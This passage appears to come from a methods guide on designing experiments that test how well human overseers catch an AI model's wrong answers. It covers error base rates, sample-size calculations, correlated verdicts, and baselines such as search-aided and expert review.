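The same overseer therefore seems reliable in a test where half the answers are wrong, but raises mostly false alarms in use if one answer in twenty is wrong. With o3-mini's rates on GPQA Diamond Plus, only about one in ten of the answers it rejected would be wrong at that error rate. An experimenter should report the detection and false-alarm rates, then use them to calculate how reliable the overseer would be at the error rate users face.

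This calculation assumes that the two rates stay the same when errors become rarer, which may not be true. Overseers who have seen 30 right answers in a row may stop checking carefully, while those who expect errors may start rejecting answers they would otherwise trust. Recchia and colleagues found weak evidence of the second effect. After 149 medical questions, they told their clinicians that GPT-4 got only 20% of the questions right. The clinician who judged every question agreed with GPT-4 69% of the time before the warning and 58% afterwards. However, the other clinicians, who shared the second judgement between them, showed no change, and the questions before and after the warning were different.

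A reasonable compromise is to measure the two rates on a set with many errors, without telling the overseers how many to expect, and then give some of them a longer set in which only one answer in twenty is wrong. If 20 overseers each checked 100 answers in this second stage, they would see 100 wrong answers in total, enough to show a large fall in the detection rate.

If a difficulty filter leaves only obscure questions in the test, the false-alarm rate will probably also be higher than in ordinary use, because right answers to obscure questions are unusually hard to confirm. Including some right answers to unfiltered questions in the test, and scoring them separately, would give a better estimate of the everyday rate.

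### How many questions to collect

The number of questions depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose overseers catch 70% of errors unaided and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of noticing if a new method raises this to 80%. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of errors each group must judge is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2] / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The experimenter can work backwards from 290 errors to the number of raw questions needed. If the answering model gets 30% of the final questions wrong, the test needs about 970 of them. If checking the answer key removes 15% of the questions, about 1,140 have to reach that stage. If only one in five survives the difficulty filter, the experimenter has to start with about 5,700.

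| Detection rates to tell apart | Errors per group | Raw questions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | 59 | about 1,200 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 | about 5,700 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 | about 24,500 |

The answering model's error rate matters just as much. If it fell from 30% to 10%, telling 70% from 80% would take about 17,000 raw questions. An experimenter should run a small pilot before commissioning questions, because a guess at any of these percentages could be far off.

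Both groups can judge the same 290 errors, so the experimenter doesn't need a separate 5,700 raw questions for each group. Comparing verdicts error by error can reduce the number further. If overseers catch 15% of all the errors only with the method and another 5% only without it, about 155 errors are enough, which would require about 3,000 raw questions. Mahmud used this paired comparison for the natural and planted bugs.

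One person's verdicts tend to resemble one another because some people are more suspicious than others, so 290 verdicts from ten people carry less information than 290 from different people. If each overseer judges 29 errors and the correlation between one person's verdicts is 0.05, the experimenter needs about 2.4 times as many verdicts, or 24 overseers per group instead of ten. The added overseers can judge the same questions, so the experimenter doesn't need more questions. Having each person judge some answers with the method and others without it avoids much of the problem, because the experimenter can then compare verdicts from the same person.

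The experimenter also needs enough right answers to measure false alarms. The 970 questions in the main example would include about 680 right answers, roughly the number needed to tell a false-alarm rate of 10% from one of 15%. A smaller sample would save overseers' time, but the experimenter could fail to notice that a method catches more errors only because it makes people more suspicious.

### Baselines to run

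A detection rate of 80% could be excellent or useless, depending on what the same overseers could do without the method. The experimenter should measure performance in several simpler conditions:

| Baseline | What the overseer gets | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer without the answer | Only the question | How many of the questions the overseer can already answer |
| Overseer with the answer | The question and the model's answer | How many errors people catch unaided |
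| Overseer with search | The same, plus a search engine | Whether ordinary checking works as well as the method |
| Expert | The question, the answer, good sources and ample time | How much room there is for improvement |
| Fixed rule | Nothing | What a rule such as "always trust the stronger model" would achieve |

Overseers should first answer each question without seeing the model's answer, since a proposed answer can influence what people think they know. Their own answers also help explain the detection rate. Overseers who know the answers to 20% of the questions, and reject one in ten of the model's answers at random on the rest, would catch 28% of its errors. A much higher rate would mean they can judge answers they couldn't have produced, for example by noticing an implausible date.

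Overseers with search should have the same amount of time as those using the oversight method being tested. If people catch 85% of errors in five minutes with a search engine and 80% in five minutes with a debate between models, the debate isn't worth using for those questions. It might still help with questions whose answers are hard to find online, so the experimenter should compare the two separately on questions that searchers failed to answer.

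A single expert may set too low an upper limit. On the FindTheFlaws medical questions, individual clinicians caught only 44% of the errors, fewer than o3-mini did. Several experts who work independently and then discuss their disagreements would provide a better limit. None of them should have helped write or check the answer key. For plain facts, the expert could be a librarian or an archivist with access to the original records, because finding a reliable source matters more than knowing the subject.
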